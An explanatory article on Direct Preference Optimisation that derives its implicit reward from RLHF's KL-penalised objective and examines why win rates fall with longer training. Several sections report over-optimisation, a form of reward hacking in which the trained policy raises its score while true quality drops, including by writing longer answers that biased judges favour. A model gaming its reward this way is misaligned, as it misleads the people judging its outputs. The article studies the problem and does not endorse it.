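# Direct Preference Optimisation: how it defines reward and why longer training can make a model worse

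## Learning from human comparisons

Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on human judgements of the form "this answer is better than that one". *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed it as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. Researchers adopted it quickly, and by March 2025 *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) had sorted its variants into four families. However, if training continues on a fixed set of judgements, the loss (the number that training pushes down) can keep falling while the model's own answers get worse. The explanation relies mostly on ideas DPO inherited from RLHF.

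### Responses, probabilities and pairs

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and whatever it has written so far. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is the product of these:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 make a response with probability 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.09. A response of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.8, has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻²⁰. Because these products get so small, researchers work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum, here about −45. The probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt add up to one, so raising some means lowering others. Researchers use the reinforcement learning term "policy" for a model viewed as a probability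 distribution over responses.

A model pretrained only on web text tends to continue a question with more text instead of answering it. Developers address this with supervised fine-tuning, in which they collect prompts with good responses and adjust the model's parameters to raise the log-probability of those responses. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the loss is the same as in pretraining, except that only the response tokens count towards it.

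In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) pointed out that training a model to imitate human demonstrations does not distinguish an invented fact from a poor choice of synonym, and that the model learns from bad demonstrations as well as good ones. Comparisons can help because many people who could not write an excellent summary can tell which of two is better. A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one chosen and one rejected. In the standard recipe, the fine-tuned model generates both responses and a human labeller picks the better one.

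Stiennon and colleagues released about 65,000 such comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. The labels are noisy even when the people are careful. On a subset of the comparisons, the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time, and the labellers they had closely trained agreed with them 77% of the time.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Turning noisy choices into scores takes an assumption about how the choices arise. The usual one is a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It supposes that each response has a hidden reward r, and that the chance of a judge preferring response A to response B depends on the difference between their rewards:

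P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If A's reward exceeds B's by 1, the chance that a judge prefers A is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹) = 1 / 1.368, or 73%. Equal rewards give 50%, a difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 4 gives 98%.

The predicted preference depends only on the difference between the two responses' rewards, so rewards of 3 and 2 give the same 73% as rewards of −7 and −8. Comparisons therefore cannot reveal the absolute level of reward for a prompt, however many are collected. DPO depends on the fact that adding a constant to the rewards of all responses to a prompt changes no predictions.

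Lambert calls the model a useful approximation, which seems about right. It gives each response a single score that applies to everyone, so it treats a pair the same way whether half of people strongly prefer one response and half strongly prefer the other, or nobody has a preference.

### A reward model, then reinforcement learning

The version of RLHF that DPO replaces has two stages after supervised fine-tuning. In the first, developers train an explicit reward model, typically a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. The loss on each pair is

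−log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) )

The reward model's loss on each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley–Terry model assigns to the judge's choice. The loss is 0.69 when the two responses have equal scores, 0.31 when the chosen response scores 1 point higher, and 1.31 when it scores 1 point lower. Developers usually train a reward model for one epoch, or full pass through the dataset, because further passes risk overfitting.

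In the second stage the policy generates responses to a stream of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm (most often proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. The objective is to maximise

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

Here E is an average over prompts and over responses sampled from the policy. The reference policy π_ref is a frozen copy of the model, normally taken after supervised fine-tuning. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from π_ref. It is the average of the logarithm of π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) over responses sampled from the policy. It is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it grows fast when the policy often produces responses that the reference policy would hardly ever produce.

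The coefficient β sets how heavily the policy is penalised for moving away from the reference policy. Suppose β is 0.1 and a response is ten times as likely under the policy as under the reference policy. The natural logarithm of ten is about 2.3, so the penalty takes 0.23 off that response's reward. At the same β, one extra point of reward offsets the penalty for a log-ratio of 10, which means making a response about 22,000 times as likely. A smaller β allows even larger changes for the same reward.

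*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of RLHF to language models, added the KL penalty to keep the policy from moving too far from the original model. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto one narrow kind of high-scoring response, and it keeps responses similar to those on which the reward model was trained. The second reason matters more for DPO. A reward model is trained on some tens of thousands of pairs, mostly from one sort of policy, and its scores for anything unlike them are extrapolations. Reinforcement learning searches for high scores, so it will find responses whose extrapolated scores are too high. According to Lambert, the KL penalty was still the most popular restraint of this kind in 2026.

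### Measuring whether a policy has improved

The reward model's score cannot show whether the policy got better, because the policy was trained to raise that score. The usual measure is the win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the policy's response to a baseline response. Stiennon and colleagues used human judges, with summaries written by Reddit users as the baseline. Their 1.3-billion-parameter policy won 61% of comparisons after RLHF, while a model ten times its size with only supervised fine-tuning won 43%.

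The DPO paper used OpenAI's model GPT-4 as the judge on the same kind of summaries and reported win rates of about 61% for DPO and 57% for PPO. The two figures of 61% come from different judges, so they can't be compared. As a check, Rafailov and colleagues also collected human votes on DPO summaries against PPO summaries. GPT-4 agreed with people 67% or 70% of the time, depending on its instructions, and people agreed with one another 65% of the time. This gives some support for using GPT-4 as a judge, but under the simpler instructions it favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. Human judges also favour longer summaries, and correcting for length lowered the preference scores in the 2020 summarisation study by about five points.

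Researchers track a model's quality during training by saving checkpoints (copies of its parameters) at intervals and measuring the win rate of each.

### Over-optimisation

Over-optimisation occurs when true quality falls while the quantity being optimised still improves. It is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Stiennon and colleagues observed it in 2020 when they trained a series of policies against an early reward model, using KL penalties of different strengths, and had human labellers judge the resulting summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, labellers liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually the model's scores were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences.

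Measuring the whole curve with human labels would have been very expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human labellers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised policies against a proxy while also recording the gold score. The experiment treated the gold score as the true reward, so they could measure the true reward as often as they liked.

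The proxy score kept climbing, and the gold score rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, they found that the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

R(d) = d · (a − b · log d)

with a and b fitted to each setting (the paper uses other letters). The constant a governs the early gain and b the spoilage. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = e^(a/b − 1), so a smaller b moves it outwards. In the experiments a barely depended on the size of the proxy, while b shrank smoothly as the proxy grew, which means that larger reward models could withstand more optimisation. Reinforcement learning was not the culprit as such. The same rise and fall appeared with best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses, keeps the one with the highest proxy score and trains no policy at all.

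Gao and colleagues also found that training a reward model for four epochs instead of one made no difference to the gold score, whereas training for one epoch on four times as much data raised it substantially. In their experiments, the KL penalty worked only as a form of early stopping. A policy trained with the penalty stopped sooner along the same curve, but at any given KL divergence its gold score was no higher than that of a policy trained without it. They warned that this second finding could be sensitive to training settings.

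Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to the policy moving towards responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Random error in the proxy would by itself slow the gains without reversing them.

These 2022 experiments used models from the GPT-3 family, and their gold standard was itself a reward model. The proxy and gold models may share mistakes that no human would make, and the design leaves out any gap between what labellers pick and what people want. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) kept the design but enlarged it, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. In its theory, the best achievable gain is roughly the square root of either the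 KL divergence allowed or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Increasing the comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises the square root of the logarithm by only about 40%. The measurements fit the theory well and clearly rule out gains in proportion to the data, though with the smallest proxy a plain logarithm fits almost as well as its square root. The experiments selected and reweighted samples from a fixed policy and trained no new one, so the result is only a guide to how much drift a dataset can support.

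Lambert distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised model does get better at its target, but the target is wrong. The two are easy to tell apart in RLHF because the target is a separate reward model, which is trained once and then used to score text from the policy that was not in the reward model's training data.

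DPO has no separate reward model. It applies the Bradley–Terry loss directly to the policy, using a log-ratio between the policy and a reference policy as the reward, and no model scores new responses during training. By Gao and colleagues' account, the policy should therefore have nothing to exploit. Yet the original DPO paper reported a slight drop in win rate late in training and raised the possibility that this was over-optimisation. A year later, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found a similar rise and fall in performance in DPO and two related methods, often before the end of the first epoch. They called this puzzling "in some sense" because, in theory, DPO learns a reward function by supervised learning, and the best policy follows from that function by a formula.

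## How DPO defines reward through log-ratios

DPO starts from a formula that gives the best policy for any reward function under the KL-penalised objective of RLHF. In 2023 Rafailov and colleagues rearranged this formula to give a reward function for which a given policy is best. They could then train a policy on preference pairs the way they would train a reward model.

### The best policy for a known reward

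Take one prompt x, and suppose that every response to it has a known reward. RLHF looks for the policy π that maximises

E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ]

This is the usual RLHF objective for a single prompt, with the KL divergence written out. To solve it, multiply each response's reference probability by exp(r / β), and divide by whatever number makes the results add up to one:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

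The divisor Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) over all possible responses to the prompt. Solving this equation for r and substituting the result into the objective leaves

β log Z(x) − β · KL( π ‖ π* )

The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is highest when π equals π*.

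Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards of 1, 0 and 0, and let β be 1. Multiplying the first probability by e gives 1.36, while the other two stay at 0.3 and 0.2, so Z is 1.86. Dividing by Z gives the best policy, about (0.73, 0.16, 0.11). Its average reward is 0.73 and its KL divergence from the reference policy is 0.11, so it scores 0.62 on the objective. The reference policy scores 0.5. A policy that always gave the first response would score only 0.31, because a KL penalty of 0.69 would be subtracted from its reward of 1.

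According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), physicists know π* as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, control theorists derived policies of the same form in the 2000s, and researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered the result. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the reference policy as a prior belief, the reward as evidence and π* as the updated belief. On this view, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty approximates π*, which is a definite target even if nobody can write it down.

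Nobody can compute the formula exactly because Z is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴⁰ possible responses of 200 tokens. Even estimating Z takes a lot of computation, so the formula was of little practical use for training before DPO.

### From the policy back to the reward

Taking the logarithm of the formula and rearranging gives the reward in terms of its best policy:

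r(x, y) = β log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

In the example, the log-ratios of the three responses are 0.38, −0.62 and −0.62. These are the original rewards of 1, 0 and 0, each reduced by log Z, which is 0.62.

The troublesome Z is still there, but it is the same for every response to a prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and in the difference Z cancels:

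r(x, A) − r(x, B) = β log( π*(A | x) / π_ref(A | x) ) − β log( π*(B | x) / π_ref(B | x) )

Everything on the right is easy to compute for a pair of responses. DPO replaces the unknown π* with the policy π that it is training, and puts this difference into the loss that RLHF uses for its reward model. The loss on one pair is

−log σ( β log( π(chosen | x) / π_ref(chosen | x) ) − β log( π(rejected | x) / π_ref(rejected | x) ) )

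The implicit reward of response y is β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ). The margin is the chosen response's implicit reward minus the rejected one's, and it is the expression inside σ. Training starts with the policy equal to the reference policy, so all implicit rewards and margins are initially zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.693.

Each training step needs four log-probabilities per pair, two from the policy and two from the reference policy. The policy generates no text during training. The loss function that Rafailov and colleagues published has fewer than ten lines of code, excluding comments. By default, they used a β of 0.1 and batches of 64 pairs, but they raised β to 0.5 for summarisation.

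The derivation works for any reference policy that gives every response some probability. Rafailov and colleagues recommend using the fine-tuned model that generated the pairs. No such model was available for Anthropic's dialogue data, so they fine-tuned another model on the chosen responses to reduce the mismatch between the reference policy and the model that had written the responses.

### Which rewards a policy can represent

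An explicit reward model can output any number for any response, but log-ratios are more constrained because the policy's probabilities must add up to one. This would be a problem if it ruled out preferences that a reward model could express.

Rafailov and colleagues show that defining reward as a log-ratio does not limit the preferences or best policies that DPO can represent. They call two reward functions equivalent if, for each prompt, they differ by a constant that is the same for all responses. Equivalent reward functions predict the same preferences under the Bradley–Terry model. They also have the same best policy, because adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt multiplies every response's unnormalised probability by the same factor, and dividing by Z cancels that factor. DPO therefore needs only one reward function from each class of equivalent functions.

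Their Theorem 1 says that, if β is positive and the reference policy gives every response some probability, each class contains a reward function of the form

r(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

for some policy π. They prove too that there is only one such function in each class, namely the one for which Z equals one. In the example above, the class of (1, 0, 0) also contains (2, 1, 1) and (11, 10, 10), and the function that DPO picks out is (0.38, −0.62, −0.62).

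*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives an example in which an engine has either low or high mileage and can be kept or replaced. The rewards recovered from the best policy are 0.76 too low for both options at low mileage and 0.10 too high for both at high mileage. Because the error is the same for both options at a given mileage, the difference between their rewards is still exact. Implicit rewards in DPO can likewise be compared between responses to the same prompt, but not across prompts. A response with an implicit reward of 2 is not necessarily better than a response to a different prompt with an implicit reward of 1.

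*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) points out that the implicit reward, averaged over responses sampled from the reference policy, equals −β · KL( π_ref ‖ π ). This average is zero at the start of training and negative once the policy has moved away from the reference, so a policy can't raise the implicit reward of every response at once.

In the proof of Theorem 1, "some policy" can be any probability distribution. A neural network with a limited number of parameters cannot produce every distribution, and one explanation for DPO's decline starts from this limitation.

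The formula also implies that every policy is the best one for its own implicit reward, as Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) state explicitly in *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*. DPO needs no reinforcement learning stage because fitting the reward function also produces the best policy for it. But this holds for bad policies too. A policy that produces gibberish is the best one for a reward function that gives gibberish high scores. Whether a policy is good depends on whether its implicit reward resembles what people want.

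Rafailov and colleagues tested how well DPO maximises the RLHF objective in a setting where they knew the true reward. A small language model, GPT-2-large, continued the openings of film reviews, and the reward was a sentiment classifier's score for how positive each continuation was. For each of 25,000 openings, they sampled four continuations and used the classifier to label all six pairs. DPO earned more reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence, even when PPO was given the classifier's own scores. In that case PPO was maximising the same objective with the correct reward, so it must have earned less because it optimised imperfectly. This is good evidence that the derivation works in practice when the labels have no noise and every sampled continuation appears in several comparisons, though most preference datasets have far fewer comparisons per prompt.

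### What each training step does

Writing r̂ for the implicit reward, the gradient of the loss on one pair is

−β · σ( r̂(rejected) − r̂(chosen) ) · [ ∇ log π(chosen) − ∇ log π(rejected) ]

Training moves the parameters against the gradient, so the part in square brackets raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The rest of the expression sets the size of the step.

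The factor σ( r̂(rejected) − r̂(chosen) ) is the probability, under the implicit rewards, that a judge prefers the rejected response. It is 0.5 at the start of training. It rises to 0.88 for a pair with a margin of −2, which the policy ranks in the wrong order, and drops to 0.12 at a margin of 2 and 0.02 at a margin of 4. Training therefore gives the most weight to the pairs that the policy gets wrong.

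This weight is also the only place where the reference policy enters the gradient, because the reference policy is frozen and its log-probabilities have no gradient. Without the weight, the method would keep making chosen responses more probable and rejected ones less probable for as long as training lasted. Rafailov and colleagues tried that on summarisation, and the model filled its summaries with the word "when" repeated dozens of times.

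In RLHF, the KL penalty applies to the text the policy generates, so the penalty grows if the policy starts producing strange text. DPO has no such term. The reference policy restrains a DPO policy by shrinking the updates on pairs that already have a large margin, and training never measures how far the policy has moved on responses outside the training pairs.

Raising the chosen response's log-probability by 1 also increases the margin by the same amount as lowering the rejected response's by 1. An update that lowers both log-probabilities will therefore still reduce the loss if the rejected response's falls further, which is how likelihood displacement can occur.

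### What β does

For the implicit rewards to predict that a judge prefers the chosen response with probability p, the margin must equal log( p / (1 − p) ), known as the logit of p. The margin is β times the gap between the two log-ratios, so the gap must be

logit(p) / β

Predicting a 90% preference requires a reward margin of 2.2, which is β times the gap between the two responses' log-ratios. The gap must therefore be 4.4 when β is 0.5 and 22 when β is 0.1. A smaller β requires the policy to move further from the reference policy to fit the same preference. This matches the role of β in RLHF, where a smaller β weakens the penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

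β also depends on how noisy the judges are. The Bradley–Terry model as usually written fixes the noise at one unit. If judges are noisier than that by a factor s, then, as Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, explains, the β in the DPO loss corresponds to the KL coefficient divided by s. Comparisons alone cannot separate the two. A 60% preference could come from a small difference in quality and careful judges, or from a large difference and careless ones.

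The relation between β and drift describes a policy that has fully fitted the preferences. Real training runs stop earlier, and because β also multiplies the gradient, it affects how fast the policy approaches that point. At the start, the derivative of the loss with respect to the gap has magnitude β/2, so a tenfold cut in β makes the first steps ten times smaller. Kruzhilov trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters at a fixed learning rate and several values of β. The final KL divergence from the reference policy rose from 0.54 per token at β = 0.01 to 0.83 at β = 0.002, as this relation predicts. At still smaller values, the policy hardly moved.

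Kruzhilov explains this by supposing that training on a pair effectively ends once the gradient drops below some tolerance τ. The gap at that point is

(1 / β) · log( β / τ − 1 )

If β is below 2τ, the gradient is under the tolerance from the start, so the policy doesn't move. As β rises above 2τ, the gap grows, peaks at a β of about 4.6τ, and then shrinks. The measured curve has this shape, but Kruzhilov estimated τ from the same runs, so the match is weaker evidence than it seems. The experiment also used plain gradient descent and values of β far below the common 0.1. Most developers use optimisers such as AdamW, which rescale their steps and hide part of the effect. At ordinary settings, a higher β probably does keep the policy closer to the reference model, as textbooks say, but measuring a trained policy's KL divergence is more reliable than inferring it from β.

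### The log-ratio is a sum over tokens

Because token probabilities multiply, a response's log-ratio is a sum with one term for each token:

log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) = Σₜ log( π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) / π_ref(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) )

Small changes in token probabilities can produce a large gap between the two log-ratios, because each log-ratio is a sum over tokens. With β at 0.1, a predicted preference of 73% requires a gap of 10, which means the policy's odds of the chosen response against the rejected one are about 22,000 times the reference model's. If both responses have 200 tokens, the policy can reach that gap by making each chosen token about 2.5% more likely and each rejected token about 2.5% less likely than under the reference model.

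Because a response's log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios, it also depends on the response's length. If every token has a log-ratio of 0.01, a response of 100 tokens has a log-ratio of 1 and a response of 300 tokens has one of 3. For this reason, one version of the method in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) divides each response's log-ratio by its number of tokens.

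Because the sum sits inside σ, the gradient gives every token in a pair the same weight, whatever its own log-ratio. Training therefore pushes down a factual error and a comma in the rejected response with equal force. The exception is any opening the two responses share, because its terms cancel. In *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization*, Oi, Ukai and colleagues (2026) trace the shared weight to the original derivation, which treats a whole response as one unit and introduces tokens only at the end. They prove a version of Theorem 1 for models that write one token at a time, and propose a loss with the sum outside the logarithm, so that each position has its own weight.

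Each token's term might be read as the reward for that token. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues tried this with a correct summary of a Reddit post about a job offer. They changed two of its details, turning the 38k offer into 250k and the entry-level position into a management position. The implicit rewards of a DPO-trained model changed mostly at the wrong details and little on the other tokens. So the model had apparently learned something about which words matter, although its training labels covered only whole responses.

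The paper also gives a theoretical reason to expect this. For a fully optimised policy, β times a token's log-ratio equals the token's own reward plus the change it causes in the value of the best continuation. A token that commits the response to a mistake therefore gets a low score immediately. But this reading is not unique, because one can shift reward from one token to its neighbour without changing any response's total. DPO fits the totals, so any sensible division among tokens is a by-product. The evidence is also limited to a few examples that the researchers inspected by eye. *Se-DPO* (Zhao, Wang and Wu, 2026) tracked token-level implicit rewards over a training run and found that the tokens with the largest values early on overlapped only partly with those at the end. It also cites earlier work that found large values on punctuation and line breaks.

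### A margin is relative to the reference policy

A positive margin means that training has raised the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, compared with the reference policy. The policy may still be more likely to produce the rejected response. Suppose the reference policy gives the chosen response a probability of 0.02 and the rejected one 0.4, and training changes these to 0.05 and 0.3. With β at 0.1, the margin is 0.12 and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.635, although the policy is still six times as likely to give the rejected response.

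Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, build a critique of DPO on cases like this. They argue that DPO is equivalent to RLHF only if the best policy under RLHF gives every chosen response more probability than the rejected one. This fails when the reference policy leans too strongly towards the rejected response, specifically when

log( π_ref(chosen | x) / π_ref(rejected | x) ) ≤ −( r(chosen) − r(rejected) ) / β

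In the example, the left side is −3.0. Reversing the order takes a reward difference of 0.3 when β is 0.1 and 3 when β is 1.

Yang and colleagues' conclusion seems too strong. The derivation of DPO does not assume that the chosen response is more likely than the rejected one. The equation for the difference in rewards holds for any two responses, and with enough comparisons DPO has the same best policy as RLHF, even where that policy favours the rejected response. Yang and colleagues accept that RLHF's best policy can do this, as a trade-off between reward and the KL penalty. Their argument does establish that the loss can fall while the policy still mostly gives the rejected response.

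Raw probabilities are also an awkward way to compare responses of different lengths. If each token has a probability of 0.8, a response of 250 tokens is about 70,000 times less likely than one of 200 tokens. A policy could write long answers most of the time and still give any particular long answer less probability than a particular short one.

### Three responses and one comparison

The examples so far have mostly involved responses that appear in a preference pair, but responses that appear in no pair matter more for DPO's later problems.

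Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and β is 0.1. The dataset has one comparison for this prompt, in which a judge chose A over B. The table shows the loss for the reference policy and four other policies that training could in principle reach.

| Probabilities of A, B, C | Implicit rewards of A, B, C | Margin | Loss |
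|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 (reference) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 | 0.018, −0.110, 0.041 | 0.128 | 0.631 |
| 0.727, 0.073, 0.2 | 0.037, −0.142, 0 | 0.179 | 0.608 |
| 0.4, 0.04, 0.56 | −0.022, −0.201, 0.103 | 0.179 | 0.608 |
| 0.01, 0.001, 0.989 | −0.391, −0.570, 0.160 | 0.179 | 0.608 |

Under the policy (0.6, 0.1, 0.3), A has become more likely and B much less likely, as intended, and the loss has dropped to 0.631. Even so, C has the highest implicit reward, because its probability grew by half while A's grew by a fifth.

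The policy (0.4, 0.04, 0.56) has a lower loss, 0.608, so by DPO's measure it is the better of the two. But A is now less likely than before training, and the policy gives C more than half the time. If C is a poor answer, the policy has got worse even though the loss fell.

The last three policies have the same loss because each makes A ten times as likely as B, and the loss for this pair depends only on that ratio, whether C has a probability of 0.2 or 0.989. Yamashita and colleagues use this property deliberately. They rank computer programs by the tests each one passes, and when one of three programs cannot be ranked against the other two, its implicit reward cancels out of the loss. However, they sample new programs from the current policy throughout training, so a bad program that became common would soon be sampled and tested. In ordinary DPO the pairs are fixed in advance, and Khorasani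 and colleagues note that preference datasets often have only one comparison per prompt.

The loss is also a poor measure of how far a policy has moved from the reference policy. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 would change the loss of the policy (0.4, 0.04, 0.56) to 0.342 without changing its probabilities. Kruzhilov found the reverse in real training, where runs with different values of β had nearly identical loss curves, but their KL divergences from the reference policy differed several-fold.

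The table lists policies that the loss permits, but training need not end at the bad ones. If each response had its own adjustable score, with probabilities proportional to the exponential of the scores, each step would raise A's score, lower B's by the same amount and leave C's unchanged. Training from the reference policy would then reach the same loss of 0.608 at about (0.79, 0.08, 0.13), with C less likely than before. A language model cannot adjust the scores separately, because it computes all its probabilities from the same parameters. A step that changes A's and B's scores therefore generally changes C's too, in a direction that the loss does not control.

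An explicit reward model trained on this one comparison would also have learned nothing directly about C. It would still give C a score, but that score would stay fixed while reinforcement learning adjusted the policy. In DPO, C's implicit reward depends on how much C's probability has changed during training. The policy (0.4, 0.04, 0.56) is the best possible policy for a reward function that puts C 0.125 above A, even though no judge compared C with anything.

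## Measured falls in win rate during training

The first hint that longer DPO training can make a policy worse was a slight late drop in win rate in the 2023 DPO paper. Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on Anthropic's dialogue data, and used GPT-4 to compare its responses with the chosen responses in the test set. The win rate peaked quickly, and they described the improvement as "fairly stable" in the plot's caption. Because they tested only one model on one dataset, the result could not show whether the later drop was over-optimisation.

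### Sixty-three training runs

In their 2024 study of scaling laws, Rafailov and colleagues looked for the decline systematically. They used about 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries and three Pythia models, with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned each model on Reddit summaries, then trained it with three losses: DPO, IPO (which aims for a fixed margin) and SLiC (whose loss reaches zero once a pair's margin reaches 1). They tried seven values of β for each combination of model and loss, for a total of 63 runs of one epoch each. To score a policy, they sampled its summaries of 256 held-out posts and had GPT-4 Turbo compare each one with the summary in the dataset. They scored the final policy and four evenly spaced intermediate checkpoints from each run.

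Final win rates are highest at an intermediate KL divergence from the reference policy. Runs with a large β stay close to that policy and improve little. As β decreases across runs, the policies move further from the reference, and their final win rates rise and then fall.

This hump compares separate runs, so it shows that a policy can move too far, but not how longer training affects a single run. Under a weak KL constraint, most of the 6.9B runs reached their best win rate within the first quarter of the epoch. After that, the win rate fell while the KL divergence kept rising. The two smaller models tended to do the same.

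A quarter of the epoch is about 23,000 pairs, or 180 steps at a batch size of 128. The learning rate was still rising to its full value for the first 150 of those steps. The win rate therefore peaked very early, before the policy had trained on any pair twice. Memorising repeated examples, the usual form of overfitting, can't explain why the win rate began to fall at that point.

Individual measurements are noisy. With 256 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so a dip of that size between two checkpoints means little. But the result is convincing because the same pattern appears across model sizes, losses and values of β. It also appeared outside Reddit summaries, when the researchers trained Google's Gemma2-2B on Anthropic's dialogue data with DPO and SLiC.

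Win rates fell sooner for smaller models. At the same β, the 1B model moved much further from its reference policy than the larger models did, won fewer comparisons, and began to over-optimise almost at once. The 6.9B model was less prone to over-optimisation. DPO and SLiC behaved alike, whereas IPO kept policies closer to the reference and their win rates fell less, with little or no fall for the 6.9B model. However, the same β does not constrain a policy equally under every loss, so some of IPO's advantage at a given β may come from a tighter constraint.

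### A formula for the rise and fall

To describe the hump, Rafailov and colleagues borrowed the curve that Gao, Schulman and Hilton had fitted to RLHF in 2022:

R(d) = d · (a − b · log d)

As before, d is the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy. The DPO experiments had no gold model, so R is instead the win rate according to GPT-4.

The curve's slope is a − b · log d − b, which is zero at the peak, where d = exp(a/b − 1) and R = b · d. R returns to zero when log d = a/b. At that point d is e (about 2.7) times its value at the peak, and the KL divergence, which is the square of d, is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

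With invented values of a = 0.1 and b = 0.04, for example, R peaks at d = exp(1.5), or about 4.5, where the KL divergence is about 20 and R is 0.18. R is back to zero when the KL divergence reaches about 148. Halving b to 0.02 moves the peak to d = exp(4), or about 55, where the KL divergence is nearly 3,000. The peak's position is so sensitive to the ratio of a to b that a modest error in fitting them can move it a long way.

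The formula fitted the win rates well, with a typical error half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the square root of the KL divergence, did about as well as the formula. The data therefore support a win rate that rises and then falls as d increases, but they don't show that the formula needs its logarithm. The formula also can't hold for all values of d. It gives a win rate of zero at d = 0, although the reference policy already wins some comparisons, and an impossible negative win rate when d is large enough.

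It seems premature to conclude from the shared curve that DPO and RLHF decline for the same reason. The curve has two free constants, so it will fit many quantities that rise and then fall.

### How much of this is length?

Part of the early rise in win rate could come from DPO making responses longer rather than better, because the judges are biased towards long responses.

DPO makes a model's answers longer, by far more than the length difference in its training data. In Anthropic's dialogue data, the chosen responses average 80 tokens and the rejected ones 76. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained Pythia-2.8B on these pairs for two epochs with β at 0.1. Within the first tenth of the first epoch, its answers were almost twice as long as the fine-tuned model's and its win rate had peaked. Answer length and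 KL divergence kept growing for the rest of training.

They then repeated the run with a correction for length. It adds a term inside σ, so the loss on a pair becomes

−log σ( margin + α · ( length of chosen − length of rejected ) )

A pair causes a smaller update when the chosen response is the longer one, because the extra term already accounts for part of the judge's preference, and a larger update when the chosen response is the shorter one. With α at 0.1, the win rate improved steadily throughout both epochs. The final policy won more comparisons than the uncorrected one. Its answers were little more than half as long, and its KL divergence was less than 40% as large.

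Park and colleagues suggest that ordinary DPO quickly learns to write longer responses, which a biased judge favours, and then fails to learn subtler things. They also found that the implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on responses from the dataset, but that length explained between 30% and 46% of its variance on the policy's own responses. Testing the implicit reward only on the preference data would therefore have missed the bias.

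The 2024 scaling study suggests that length does not explain the whole decline. When Rafailov and colleagues applied the same correction to Reddit summaries, again with the 2.8B model, the win rate still rose and then fell as KL divergence increased, and the fall may have been worse. The corrected policies did better once the researchers adjusted the win rate for length, but they did worse than ordinary DPO in part of the range. It isn't clear why the correction worked so much better on dialogue. One difference is that the dialogue result follows a single setting through training, while the summary result compares many settings.

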